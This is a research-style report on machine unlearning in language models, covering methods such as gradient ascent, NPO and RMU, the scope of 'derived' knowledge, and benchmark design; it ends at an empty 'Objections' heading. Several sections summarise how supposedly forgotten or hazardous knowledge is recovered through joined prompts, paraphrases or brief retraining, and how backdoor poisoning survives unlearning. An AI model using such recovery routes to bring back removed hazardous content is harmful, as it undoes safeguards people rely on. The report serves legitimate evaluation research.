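# Derivative knowledge in machine unlearning: what counts as derived from forgotten data, and how it is measured

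## What machine unlearning is asked to remove

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen parts of its training data. Someone may request this under the right to erasure in European data protection law, or a publisher may object that a developer used its books without a licence. Developers may also want a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon, or want to remove the influence of false records that an attacker planted in the training data.

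An unlearning request usually specifies the data to be forgotten. It is less clear what else the model should forget, because a model learns more from a document than its sentences. It can restate the facts in other words, combine them with facts from elsewhere, and write new text in the author's style. Researchers have no standard name for this additional knowledge. This report uses "derivative knowledge" for anything outside the specified data that restates, supports, follows from or generalises from that data.

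Machine unlearning has been concerned with derived data from the start. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which gave unlearning its name, describes how computer systems derive new data from the data they hold. A recommendation engine, for example, turns film ratings into similarity scores and uses those scores to make predictions. Cao and Yang called the whole network of copies and results the data's lineage, and wanted systems to forget the lineage along with the data. A member of their lab had experienced the problem himself. He lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and after he deleted the search, his phone kept receiving news about the show.

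### How training spreads a document over a model

A database keeps each record in a known place, and deleting one row leaves the others unchanged. A language model is instead a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training usually begins with random parameters. The training program feeds in a small batch of text and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a training sentence that gives Susan's phone number. Training on that sentence slightly changes a great many parameters, which the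 model also uses for everything else it can do, and creates no separate entry for Susan.

Nobody can simply reverse the change that one document makes to a model's parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training is incremental, so each document's effect depends on all the changes before it and affects all those after it. Training is also partly random, because of the random order of the batches and the timing of parallel computations. If an engineer trains a finished model on one more item, there is no efficient way to compute the earlier model from the later one, so the engineer can recover it only from a saved copy.

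Cao and Yang rewrote several simpler learning algorithms so that the model depended on the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget an item, the system subtracts its term from each sum and updates the model. This took less than a second for a detector of malicious JavaScript, while retraining took over a day. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that no efficient version of this approach exists for deep neural networks, which include language models.

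### The sets and the models

Let $D$ be the full training set. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ that someone wants the model to unlearn, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest. The original model is trained on all of $D$, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on $R$ alone. An unlearning procedure takes the original model and the forget set and returns an unlearned model, which should resemble the retrained model and take much less computation to produce.

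Experimenters apply these definitions somewhat loosely. They often write $F$ as a list of facts or questions rather than training documents, and their retain set is usually a sample of what the model should keep, or even substitute data from another source. The choice of retain set matters because a procedure can protect only what that set represents.

Unlearning is exact when the procedure produces the same distribution of models as retraining would. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on identical data end in different parameters. Retraining meets this definition, so the practical question is how to avoid doing all of it. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, trained one model per shard and combined their predictions by vote. Only the model whose shard held a deleted item then needs retraining, and it can restart from a state saved just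 before that item was introduced. On two simple classification tasks, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the large image collection ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from a model already trained on other data recovered much of the lost accuracy. A developer has to set up the shards before training starts, so the scheme doesn't help with a language model that already exists.

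### Three approximate methods

Approximate unlearning only requires a model that behaves roughly like one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Most experiments on language models train the original model a little further, with a loss designed to undo some of what it learned. Three such methods are common.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

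$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the text $x$. Minimising this loss pushes down the probability of every continuation in the forget set. Unfortunately the logarithm has no floor, and the push stays about as strong after the model has stopped producing the text. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent by itself, the model's general abilities soon collapsed and it wrote gibberish.

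Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the current probability with the one in the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, each item's gradient is its gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks towards 0 as $r$ falls. Items that the model no longer produces therefore stop affecting its training. As the setting $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods had struggled to make a model forget a tenth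 of the authors. NPO, with an added loss term for the retain set, gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of them.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model instead of on its output probabilities. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a layer, draw one random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and keep it fixed. They then train the model on

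$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert M_{\mathrm{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\lVert M_{\mathrm{new}}(t) - M_{\mathrm{old}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $M(t)$ is the activation at that layer for token $t$, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are settings. The first term drags activations on forget-set text towards a large, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot use. The second holds activations on retain-set text where they were. Li and colleagues measured the effect with their own multiple-choice questions on hazardous science, where guessing scores 25%. RMU cut the accuracy of the language model Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and took only one point off its score on a broad test of general knowledge.

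### Removal and suppression

That drop may not be a deletion. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims now called "unlearning": removal, which ends the influence of chosen data on a model's parameters, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely, though the parameters may still hold the information.

Suppression and removal can each happen without the other. A filter that blocks Susan's phone number suppresses it without removing anything from the model. Deleting the number from the data and retraining fully removes it, but the new model could still print it because it has learned from other people's numbers what a phone number looks like. Bogen and colleagues make the same argument about Spiderman. If a developer retrains without the copyrighted pictures it managed to find, the training data still includes photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Retraining without comic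 books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would remove far more than anyone asked for. The developer has to decide what to exclude before retraining, so the retrained model is a less neutral basis for comparison than its usual nickname, the "gold standard", suggests.

Under this division, most unlearning methods for language models count as suppression. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and RMU as obfuscation, which makes a model uninformative on certain inputs without making it behave like a retrained one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a scale from behavioural suppression, through weakened internal representations, to true forgetting, and places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level. There is considerable evidence for this placement, including experiments cited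 by Yoon and colleagues in which a paraphrased question, a little further training or merely storing the parameters at lower precision brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten.

Li and colleagues report contrary results. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the activations of models treated with RMU, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded on the original model within 50 steps and failed on the treated one after 2,500. RMU therefore did more than make the models refuse to answer, but these tests rule out only two ways of extracting the knowledge, and the search was tried on just two prompts. Li and colleagues also concede that a method which alters only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

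### Listed items or everything learned from them

Even if removal succeeded, it would still be unclear what had to be removed. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, distinguish two goals. Data-level unlearning yields a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the exact items in the forget set. Knowledge-level unlearning erases all knowledge and behaviour that a model could learn or derive from those items. They associate the first with privacy and the second with copyright and safety. Someone who wants a model to unlearn a novel will often expect it to get worse at writing fan fiction based on that novel too.

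The goals of removing data and removing knowledge conflict whenever the retain set contains the same information as the forget set. If a deleted article reported a fact that a retained article also reports, a model that has perfectly unlearned the first article can still state the fact. This is correct if the goal was to remove the article's data, but a failure if the goal was to remove the knowledge, in which case the forget set is only what Jia and colleagues call a "partial" proxy for the real target. In work on hazardous biology, for example, Li and colleagues used a collection of published papers as their forget set and hoped that the effect would spread from this sample to the whole dangerous subject. It did, but the model also lost much of its introductory virology, which nobody had meant to delete. Their retain set, a general collection of Wikipedia text, was too broad to prevent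 this.

How far unlearning should extend is often a matter of judgement. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) considers a request to unlearn that Joe Biden is president of the United States. The statement appears across news reports, books and casual messages, so unlearning a handful of examples would not be enough, even if a method unlearned them exactly. Liu also asks whether a request to unlearn Biden himself would extend to the colour of his cat. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. They conclude that such boundaries are policy choices, and that the word "unlearning" should mean only the data-level goal. Jia and colleagues think it is a mistake for unlearning to stop at the listed items, since language models are designed to generalise.

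Both camps in the dispute over the term need an account of what depends on the forget set. If a model became better at mathematics by training on a set of worked solutions, a model retrained without them would presumably be worse at it, so even strict data-level unlearning has to remove part of a general skill. The field still lacks an account of what depends on the forget set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey from January, lists the choice of what to erase and what to preserve among the field's persistent challenges. In September, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that how researchers construct the target affects the results they report.

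Forget and retain sets can miss knowledge that a model infers from its training data, as a slightly extended example from Bogen and colleagues shows. One training sentence states that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another states that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Susan asks the developer to delete where she lives, so the second sentence goes into the forget set and the first stays in the retain set. A model trained on both may also have learned that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. No document contains that statement, so it is in neither set, but it depends on the sentence Susan wanted removed, and anyone who knows about the party can use it to infer her city. This raises the questions of whether the model should forget that statement too, and how a tester could check whether it had.

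## Four senses in which knowledge is derived from data

Carlos's visit to Philadelphia follows from the sentence that Susan wants deleted. A model can also learn a writing style from a deleted document, although the text doesn't logically imply that style. Other facts make the deleted content easy to infer, even though the model learned them elsewhere. "Derived" can refer to any of these, and a test for one can miss the others.

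*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) counts an AI system as knowing something if it is encoded in a way that lets the system reproduce it or act on it under suitable conditions. This minimal sense of knowledge doesn't require the system to have beliefs.

One small example will do for all the senses. Document $d$ says that Ada works for a company called Brill, and someone asks the developer to make the model unlearn it. The retain set contains three related facts:

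- $r_1$: All Brill staff work in Ghent.
- $r_3$: Ben works for Brill.
- $r_4$: Ada and Ben have the same employer.

In this example, everyone has exactly one employer. No document states where Ada works, but $d$ and $r_1$ together imply the fact $c$, that Ada works in Ghent. A later variant adds a retained directory, $r_2$, that states $c$ directly.

### Restatements and consequences

A restatement is the forgotten content in other words, in reverse order or under another name. "Brill employs Ada" and "Brill's staff includes Ada" both restate $d$. Any reason for deleting $d$ probably applies to them too.

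A consequence is a different fact that follows from the forgotten content, alone or together with retained facts. Ada's place of work, $c$, is a consequence of $d$ and $r_1$. It doesn't mention Brill, and someone could know it without knowing who employs her.

Research on knowledge editing, which replaces a fact in a model instead of removing it, already tests for both restatements and consequences. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sets out six criteria, illustrated with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The edited model should also assign the sibling to "Prince Roger Nelson", which restates the edit under another name. It should be able to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records and the professions of Prince's siblings, which are consequences that need a second fact. A criterion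 for logical rules covers some of each kind. Concluding that the new sibling has Prince as a sibling only reverses the edit, while concluding that a building is in a country because its city is there yields a new fact. The last two criteria check that other facts, such as Prince's other siblings and his mother, stay the same.

Aliases are a borderline case because they also depend on a retained premise. A model can apply a fact about "Prince" to "Prince Roger Nelson" only if it has retained the information that both names refer to the same man. It still makes sense to count statements that use an alias as restatements, because they reveal the whole forgotten fact.

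### Supporting facts

Suppose the model has lost $d$, every restatement of it, and $c$. Anyone can still learn from it that Ben works for Brill ($r_3$) and that Ada has the same employer as Ben ($r_4$), and conclude that Ada works for Brill. $r_3$ and $r_4$ are supporting facts, meaning retained facts that help to entail the forgotten one. To block the conclusion, the developer also has to remove either $r_3$ or $r_4$, and the request does not specify which.

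A consequence can be inferred from the forgotten fact, while a supporting fact can be used to infer it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, find the same contrast between research on editing and research on "deep unlearning", which aims to make a fact impossible to infer. Editing changes a premise and checks what follows from it, whereas deep unlearning starts from the target fact and searches for the premises behind it. In their example, a model that no longer outputs the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

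The wording of a fact doesn't show whether it supports $d$ or is derived from it. The fact that Ada and Ben share an employer supports $d$ when combined with $r_3$, but it also follows from $d$ and $r_3$. If no retained document had mentioned it, and the model had learned it only by training on both employment records, it would be a consequence of $d$ and its presence in the model would depend on the forgotten document. In the example, a retained document states it, so its presence doesn't depend on $d$. A tester who only questions the model cannot distinguish these two cases.

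The remaining facts can support a forgotten fact without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, consider a model that has to forget who runs a company. It may still retain the facts that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, each of which is some evidence that this person runs the company. They also describe a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so the inference isn't certain, but few people would hesitate to make it.

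### Generalisations

A generalisation is a pattern, style or skill that the model acquired from the forgotten data and applies to new text. A model can learn very little of this kind from a single sentence about Ada, so suppose the forget set contains a thousand profiles of Brill's employees. The model might learn how Brill writes a staff profile. If most of the profiles mention Ghent, it might also expect any new Brill employee to work there, even if no document stated the rule in $r_1$. That expectation doesn't strictly follow even from all thousand profiles together, since the next employee could work in Antwerp.

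Jia and colleagues give authorial style and the reasoning patterns of a specialist field as examples of what a deletion request may have to cover. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for competence that is plausibly attributable to the forget set and reaches beyond its examples. Their clearest case is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants records so that a model misbehaves whenever a trigger phrase appears. A model could lose every planted sentence and still misbehave, and in experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour. Their term is somewhat broader than "generalisation" as used here, since it also includes facts that a paraphrased question can recover.

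### Learned from, follows from, allows recovery of

The four senses rest on three relations between knowledge and $d$. The model learned something from $d$ if it would lack that knowledge had it never seen $d$ in training. Something follows from $d$ if $d$ logically implies it, regardless of whether any model exists. Remaining knowledge allows recovery of $d$ if a person, or the model itself, can work out $d$ from it.

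The directory $r_2$ shows that these relations differ. It is a retained document stating that Ada works in Ghent, so a retrained model could learn $c$ from it, even though $c$ also follows from $d$ and $r_1$. A developer who removed $c$ would delete the content of a document that nobody had objected to. Even without the directory, $r_1$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ together imply $c$, so a retrained model that reasons well enough could infer it.

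The table shows which facts have to go if a request covers each sense.

| Sense | What must go, besides $d$ | What the directory $r_2$ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "Brill employs Ada" and similar sentences | Nothing |
| Consequence | $c$, and also one of $r_1$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ if nobody should be able to work $c$ out again | The directory entry would have to go too |
| Supporting fact | $r_3$ or $r_4$ | Nothing, since many people in Ghent work for other firms |
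| Generalisation | Any pattern or skill that a retrained model would lack | Nothing |

Experiments also give a reason to distinguish "learned from" from "follows from". *PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning personal data, found that removing some details also affected related ones, and that these side effects did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. With only 5% of the forget set, drawn from the Enron emails, one type of attack recovered less than 1% of the forgotten details and less than 1% of the associated data. Another type still recovered much of both. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) suggest that a gradient-based method may suppress two researchers together because their names often occur together in the training data, even if their work has nothing in common. Logical consequences are therefore a poor guide to what unlearning will disturb,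 and the loss of a neighbouring fact does not show that the fact was derived from the forget set.

### Hard cases

The conclusion $c$ needs both the forgotten premise $d$ and the retained premise $r_1$, so it derives from $r_1$ as much as from $d$. If Brill asked the developer to forget where its staff work, $c$ would be a consequence of that forgotten data too. The consequences of a forget set therefore depend on the retain set, and can change when someone adds or deletes a retained document.

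The model may have stored $c$ during training, or it may combine the two premises only when asked. Unlearning $d$ is enough to prevent that combination, but a stored copy of $c$ can survive. If the model still places Ada in Ghent afterwards, the tester has to rule out the route through Ben before concluding that such a copy exists. Surviving consequences also vary in how much they matter. Ghent has many employers, so $c$ reveals little about Brill, whereas Carlos's destination reveals Susan's city and is therefore both a consequence of the deleted sentence and a supporting fact for it.

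Bogen and colleagues raise the case of a model that is retrained without Susan's phone number but prints it by chance. None of the four senses applies here. If the model knows the area code and picks the remaining seven digits at random, it will produce any given number about once in ten million attempts. It learned nothing from Susan's record, and nothing in the output links the digits to her. To find evidence of retained data, a tester would have to show that the unlearned model connects the number with Susan more often than a retrained one does. If Susan wants the digits never to appear, she is asking for suppression.

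Bogen and colleagues also describe a medical case in which the output is not accidental. A developer retrains a model without one person's records, but the training data still covers many similar people. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model infers the person's state of health. Patterns learned from other patients support the inference, and the user supplies the other premises. Removing the person's records could not have prevented this, because part of the support lies outside the model.

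"Spiderman" is harder to handle because a model generalises the concept from many pictures, not from any particular set. Removing a narrow list of copyrighted images is therefore not enough, but a list broad enough to work removes too much. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse, apparently because it learned from people's own photographs of places such as Disney World. Bogen and colleagues see the same difficulty in chemistry, where a school curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing all the supporting facts would mean removing school chemistry, even though each fact is harmless and useful.

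Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested this problem on songs and books. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers the step before unlearning, in which someone turns a request such as "stop reproducing this song" into a list of training data. Unlearning with forget sets built by searching the data did not selectively suppress the requested passages. A stronger procedure, which took the evaluation into account when choosing data, almost eliminated those passages, but it also substantially suppressed passages nobody had requested and damaged general abilities to a degree that varied between models. These experiments concern verbatim text, which should be easier to delimit than a character or a concept.

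### Is the scope of unlearning subjective?

A developer who accepts all four senses must still decide how far to follow each one. In the talk *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase compares unlearning with belief revision (the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs) and argues that this scope is unclear. For example, he asks whether a model that must unlearn who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020 should also change its answers about how many men have held the office and who was deputy prime minister that year.

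Hase argues that some of these knock-on changes, or ripple effects, are desirable, so it is a mistake to divide everything into a forget set that must change and a retain set that must not. But which changes are desirable is "highly subjective". He concludes that both the methods and their evaluations suffer without a well-defined target.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why it is hard to determine what follows from a changed belief. Giving up a true claim often leaves many possible worlds, with little reason to prefer one over another. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it is unclear where he or she would live instead. Conclusions also depend on background beliefs, so two rational agents can respond differently to the same evidence. Finally, many connections between facts are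 only probable. Someone who learns that an animal is a vertebrate should revise their estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but it is difficult to say by how much.

These problems are a little less severe for unlearning than for editing. Unlearning $d$ doesn't require working out what else would be true if Ada worked somewhere else. It only requires making the model uncertain about her employer. But it is unclear how confident the model should be that Ada works in Ghent once $d$ is gone, because that depends on all the other information it has about her and about Ghent.

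At least one unlearning paper now takes ripple effects into account, though Hase knew of none when he wrote. Rinberg and colleagues generated questions at increasing distances from topics in hazardous biology and used them to test eight unlearning methods. All eight did the most damage close to the target and less further away. But the study measures distance by similarity between Wikipedia articles, which is not the same as derivation. For example, when neighbours are ranked by a search system, the article closest to "Agent Orange" is about an album of that name. Rinberg and colleagues also decline to say what a good result would look like between the two extremes, because different applications call for different trade-offs. Their measurements therefore do not refute Hase's main point.

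No scope suits every request, so it is best to set the scope for each one by stating a purpose, a set of rules and a reasoner. The purpose determines which knowledge matters. If Ada wants to keep her employer secret, $r_3$ or $r_4$ must be removed, but $c$ can probably stay. If she is hiding from someone who might look for her at work, both $c$ and the directory entry must be removed. If the only complaint is that the developer had no right to use document $d$, all the retained facts can stay, and the unlearning has not failed if the model deduces her employer from them.

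The rules determine which facts follow from which. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a fact as deeply unlearned only relative to a given list of rules. Under one rule, if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. This is wrong for stepchildren, but because the rule is listed, anyone can see it and object. Cohen and colleagues similarly test only facts within two steps of an edit, a limit that is arbitrary but gives the test a definite boundary.

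The reasoner determines how much indirect evidence is too much. Wei and colleagues represent it by a function $f$, which scores how strongly the facts still in the model, $\mathcal{G}$, support the target fact $e$. Unlearning succeeds if

$$f(\mathcal{G}, e) \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount of support that the tester is willing to tolerate. This makes room for evidence like the crater on Mount Fuji, which no strict rule would capture. In practice human experts or a strong language model have to stand in for $f$, and they bring their own background beliefs with them.

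This reply narrows the disagreement over scope but doesn't make the choice objective. As Yoon and colleagues point out, even an evaluation based on a formal graph of facts needs a stopping point, and the training data cannot determine it. But people who agree on the purpose, the rules and the reasoner should also agree on whether $c$ must be removed. Otherwise, they can at least see where they differ. The reasoner is probably the weakest of the three, because a more capable one may recover a fact that an earlier one could not, so a verdict of "unlearned" can become outdated without any change to the model. The reply also works only for facts. No list of rules specifies what follows from a prose style or a skill in mathematics, so for generalisations the tester still has to ask what the model would be like if it had never seen the data.

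## Why evaluation needs a derivative set

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has unlearned something usually asks it about the forget set. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 papers from that year. They found that 82% relied on one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Questions of this kind may not reveal whether a model still places Ada in Ghent or can still write a staff profile in Brill's style. For that, a tester needs a derivative set, meaning test items that lie outside the forget set and probe what the model derived from it. Jia and colleagues argue for building one, and their case rests on four premises:

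1. Some requests aim at knowledge, not only at text.
2. Models generalise beyond the text they saw.
3. A score on the forget set can improve while this wider knowledge stays.
4. Ordinary learning has held-out data on which to check generalisation, and unlearning has none.

If all four are true, a tester who cares about the wider knowledge has to build a test set for it.

Few people dispute the first premise, though some would rather not call such requests unlearning. When a journal retracts a paper, a developer may want a model to drop the finding in every wording. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, mention a fabricated disease, "Bixonimania", that models treated as real. Poisoned data is another example. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, studied image classifiers with a backdoor when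 the defender had identified only a tenth of the planted images. Retraining without the identified images was perfect unlearning by the strictest data-level standard, but it was almost useless to the defender because the attack still worked 76–100% of the time.

The second premise nearly describes the purpose of training. Jia and colleagues make it precise by saying that a model has generalised from the forget set to some text outside it if training on the forget set lowers the model's loss on that text. This criterion is very broad. Training on a novel also teaches a model a little about English dialogue, and nobody who asks for the novel's removal wants the model to get worse at writing dialogue. So the premise is true, but it doesn't determine which generalisations should be removed.

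A simple filter shows that the third premise can hold. Thaker and colleagues wrote one for TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, that replaced the model's answer with a refusal whenever the question or answer contained the full name of an author in the forget set. It blocked every forget-set question in the two smaller versions of the task and 99.7% in the largest, and it left the retain-set answers unchanged. Like the filter on Susan's phone number, it only suppressed answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether real unlearning methods have a similar fault.

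### The fan-fiction experiment

Jia and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the language model Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them. One of the novels, "Book X", came out after the model's original training cutoff, so the model can't have known it before fine-tuning. They then used NPO to make the model unlearn Book X, with the other 11 novels as the retain set, and tested the resulting model on Book X's fan fiction.

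Their score was Min-k%, a method for guessing whether a sentence was in a model's training data. It uses only the tokens in the sentence to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on the sentence, and a tester of unlearning would count the sentence as not yet forgotten.

They also measured how far each fan-fiction sentence $y$ lay from the novel. They averaged the model's last-layer activations over the sentence to get a vector $e(y)$, called an embedding, and computed

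$$d(y) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{x \in N(y)} \lVert e(y) - e(x) \rVert,$$

where $N(y)$ contains the 100 sentences of Book X closest to $y$. Since all the fan fiction builds on the novel, Jia and colleagues reasoned that a sound score should not depend on $d(y)$. In fact the two were clearly correlated. The further a sentence was from the novel, the more likely Min-k% was to class it as not unlearned.

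The experiment shows that a tester who samples fan fiction resembling the novel will report more successful unlearning than one who samples the rest. A good score on the novel is therefore a poor guide to the score on related text.

The correlation doesn't show that the model kept knowledge it had derived from Book X. The fine-tuning data included the fan fiction itself, which made up about 47 of the 82 megabytes, while Book X made up less than one. Min-k% is meant to detect training text, and the fan fiction sentences were training text that nobody had put in the forget set. A model retrained without Book X would have seen them too and would presumably also get high scores on them. The correlation may also arise because fan fiction contains many sentences like "She closed the door and sat down", which don't depend on the novel and which any model predicts well. Jia and colleagues are right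 that a distant sentence can still carry information from the novel, but their plot doesn't separate the sentences that do from those that don't.

A retrained model would help to settle the matter. One could fine-tune two models on the same material, one with Book X and one without. Its fan fiction would have to be kept out of both, because the retrained model could otherwise learn about the novel from it, a problem with retained data that *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) also notes. After unlearning Book X from the first model, any remaining difference between the two on the fan fiction would be a sign of what NPO had failed to remove. Jia and colleagues dismiss comparison with retrained models as too expensive for language models. That is fair for a model's original training, but here only the fine-tuning would need repeating. In their main experiments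 they replaced the fan fiction with automatically generated sentences, which avoids testing on training text, but they still had no retrained model for comparison.

### Small changes to benchmark questions

A year earlier, Thaker and colleagues had shown that a small change to the prompts can undermine a benchmark result. They joined pairs of TOFU questions so that each prompt asked about one author in the forget set and one in the retain set. As hoped, a retrained model made up an answer about the first author and named the second correctly. The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. In one example, a method called ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, let the whole prompt through, and the model correctly named the author it had supposedly forgotten.

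They also took ordinary multiple-choice questions from the retain set and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. This should make no difference to anyone who knows the right answer, and the original model generally did slightly better after the change. The accuracy of a model treated with RMU fell by about 28 percentage points, almost to chance. This is the opposite failure, because the model could no longer use knowledge it was supposed to keep.

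These altered questions ask for the same facts as before, so they are not a derivative set, but they do cast doubt on the third premise. If joining two questions can reverse a verdict of "forgotten", that verdict is very weak evidence about consequences or style. Thaker and colleagues recommended that benchmarks include held-out questions in formats that a method's developers have not seen.

Much of the same group then built a benchmark, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which adds joined questions to four existing benchmarks and swaps a wider range of forget-set terms into multiple-choice answers. With the swapped terms, RMU's accuracy again dropped, from 61% to 50%, while gradient ascent and NPO hardly changed. The results on joined questions are harder to interpret. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the overlap between the model's answers to retain-set questions and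 the original model's answers fell from 0.31 to 0.14 when a Harry Potter question came first. Unlearning may not be responsible for the whole drop, because *BLUR* reports no such figure for the original model, and in one of its examples the original model also answers differently when it gets two questions at once.

*BLUR* also tests whether a little more training restores the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues trained the same unlearned model on a passage about the character Harry Potter that contained none of the answers to the test questions. Overlap with the original answers about the books rose from 0.29 to 0.49. Training on meaningless filler text left it at 0.29. Some of the knowledge had apparently survived in a form that the forget-set questions did not reveal.

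### The missing held-out set

In ordinary machine learning, a tester sets some examples aside before training. They come from the same source as the training data, so the model's score on them shows whether it has learned a pattern or only memorised examples. Jia and colleagues point out that unlearning has no natural equivalent of this held-out set. The forget set contains only the data to be removed, and usually nobody has defined which other texts are close enough to it to serve as a check. A tester could withhold part of the forget set from the unlearning procedure, but the unlearning request covers that part too.

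Image classification is a partial exception. If the request is to forget a whole class of images, new images of that class make an obvious held-out set. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) used such images to test models that had unlearned 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. The unlearned models' classification accuracy was much like a retrained model's, but every unlearned model's internal features were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. So even when a natural held-out set exists, passing an accuracy test on it doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

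A novel or a personal record doesn't belong to a class that a tester can sample from, so someone has to write the test items. For scientific claims, Paul and colleagues wrote up to eight questions about each claim, divided them into two sets, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. For computer science claims in the model OLMo-3-7B, they used gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 94% to 58% on the unlearned questions, but only from 89% to 88% on the others. A tester who used only the unlearned questions would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten about the claims.

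In the reverse experiment, unlearning the second set lowered the model's score by 16 points on the first set and only 6 on the second, the actual target. This result doesn't fit well with Paul and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting stays largely within the targeted set. In some runs on Llama 3, scores on both sets fell sharply. With NPO on medical claims, for example, accuracy dropped from 72% to 27% on the targeted questions and from 56% to 15% on the others, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 65% to 47%. A low score on a derivative set can therefore mean either that the model has forgotten the claim or that it has got worse overall.

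The target score for a derivative set is less obvious than for ordinary held-out data, which comes with correct answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue against a target of zero when testing a network's internal layers, because a simple classifier can often pick out a forgotten class even in a network that was not trained on it, if the class resembles others. They instead train several models without the forgotten data and check whether the unlearned model's score falls within their range. A score well above the range suggests hidden knowledge, and one well below it suggests that the procedure erased too much. The same reasoning applies to questions, since a model that was not trained on a novel can still guess some of its plot.

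Benchmarks have started to test more than the original forget examples. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents SUITE, which uses different wordings for training and testing and reserves indirect questions for the test. *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage* describes a framework that generates its questions from what the model knew before unlearning. Xu and colleagues list DUSK, a benchmark whose documents overlap, so that a method has to distinguish content found only in the forget set from shared knowledge. Still, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, October 2026) described testing on the original forget examples as "the current default".

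### Objections

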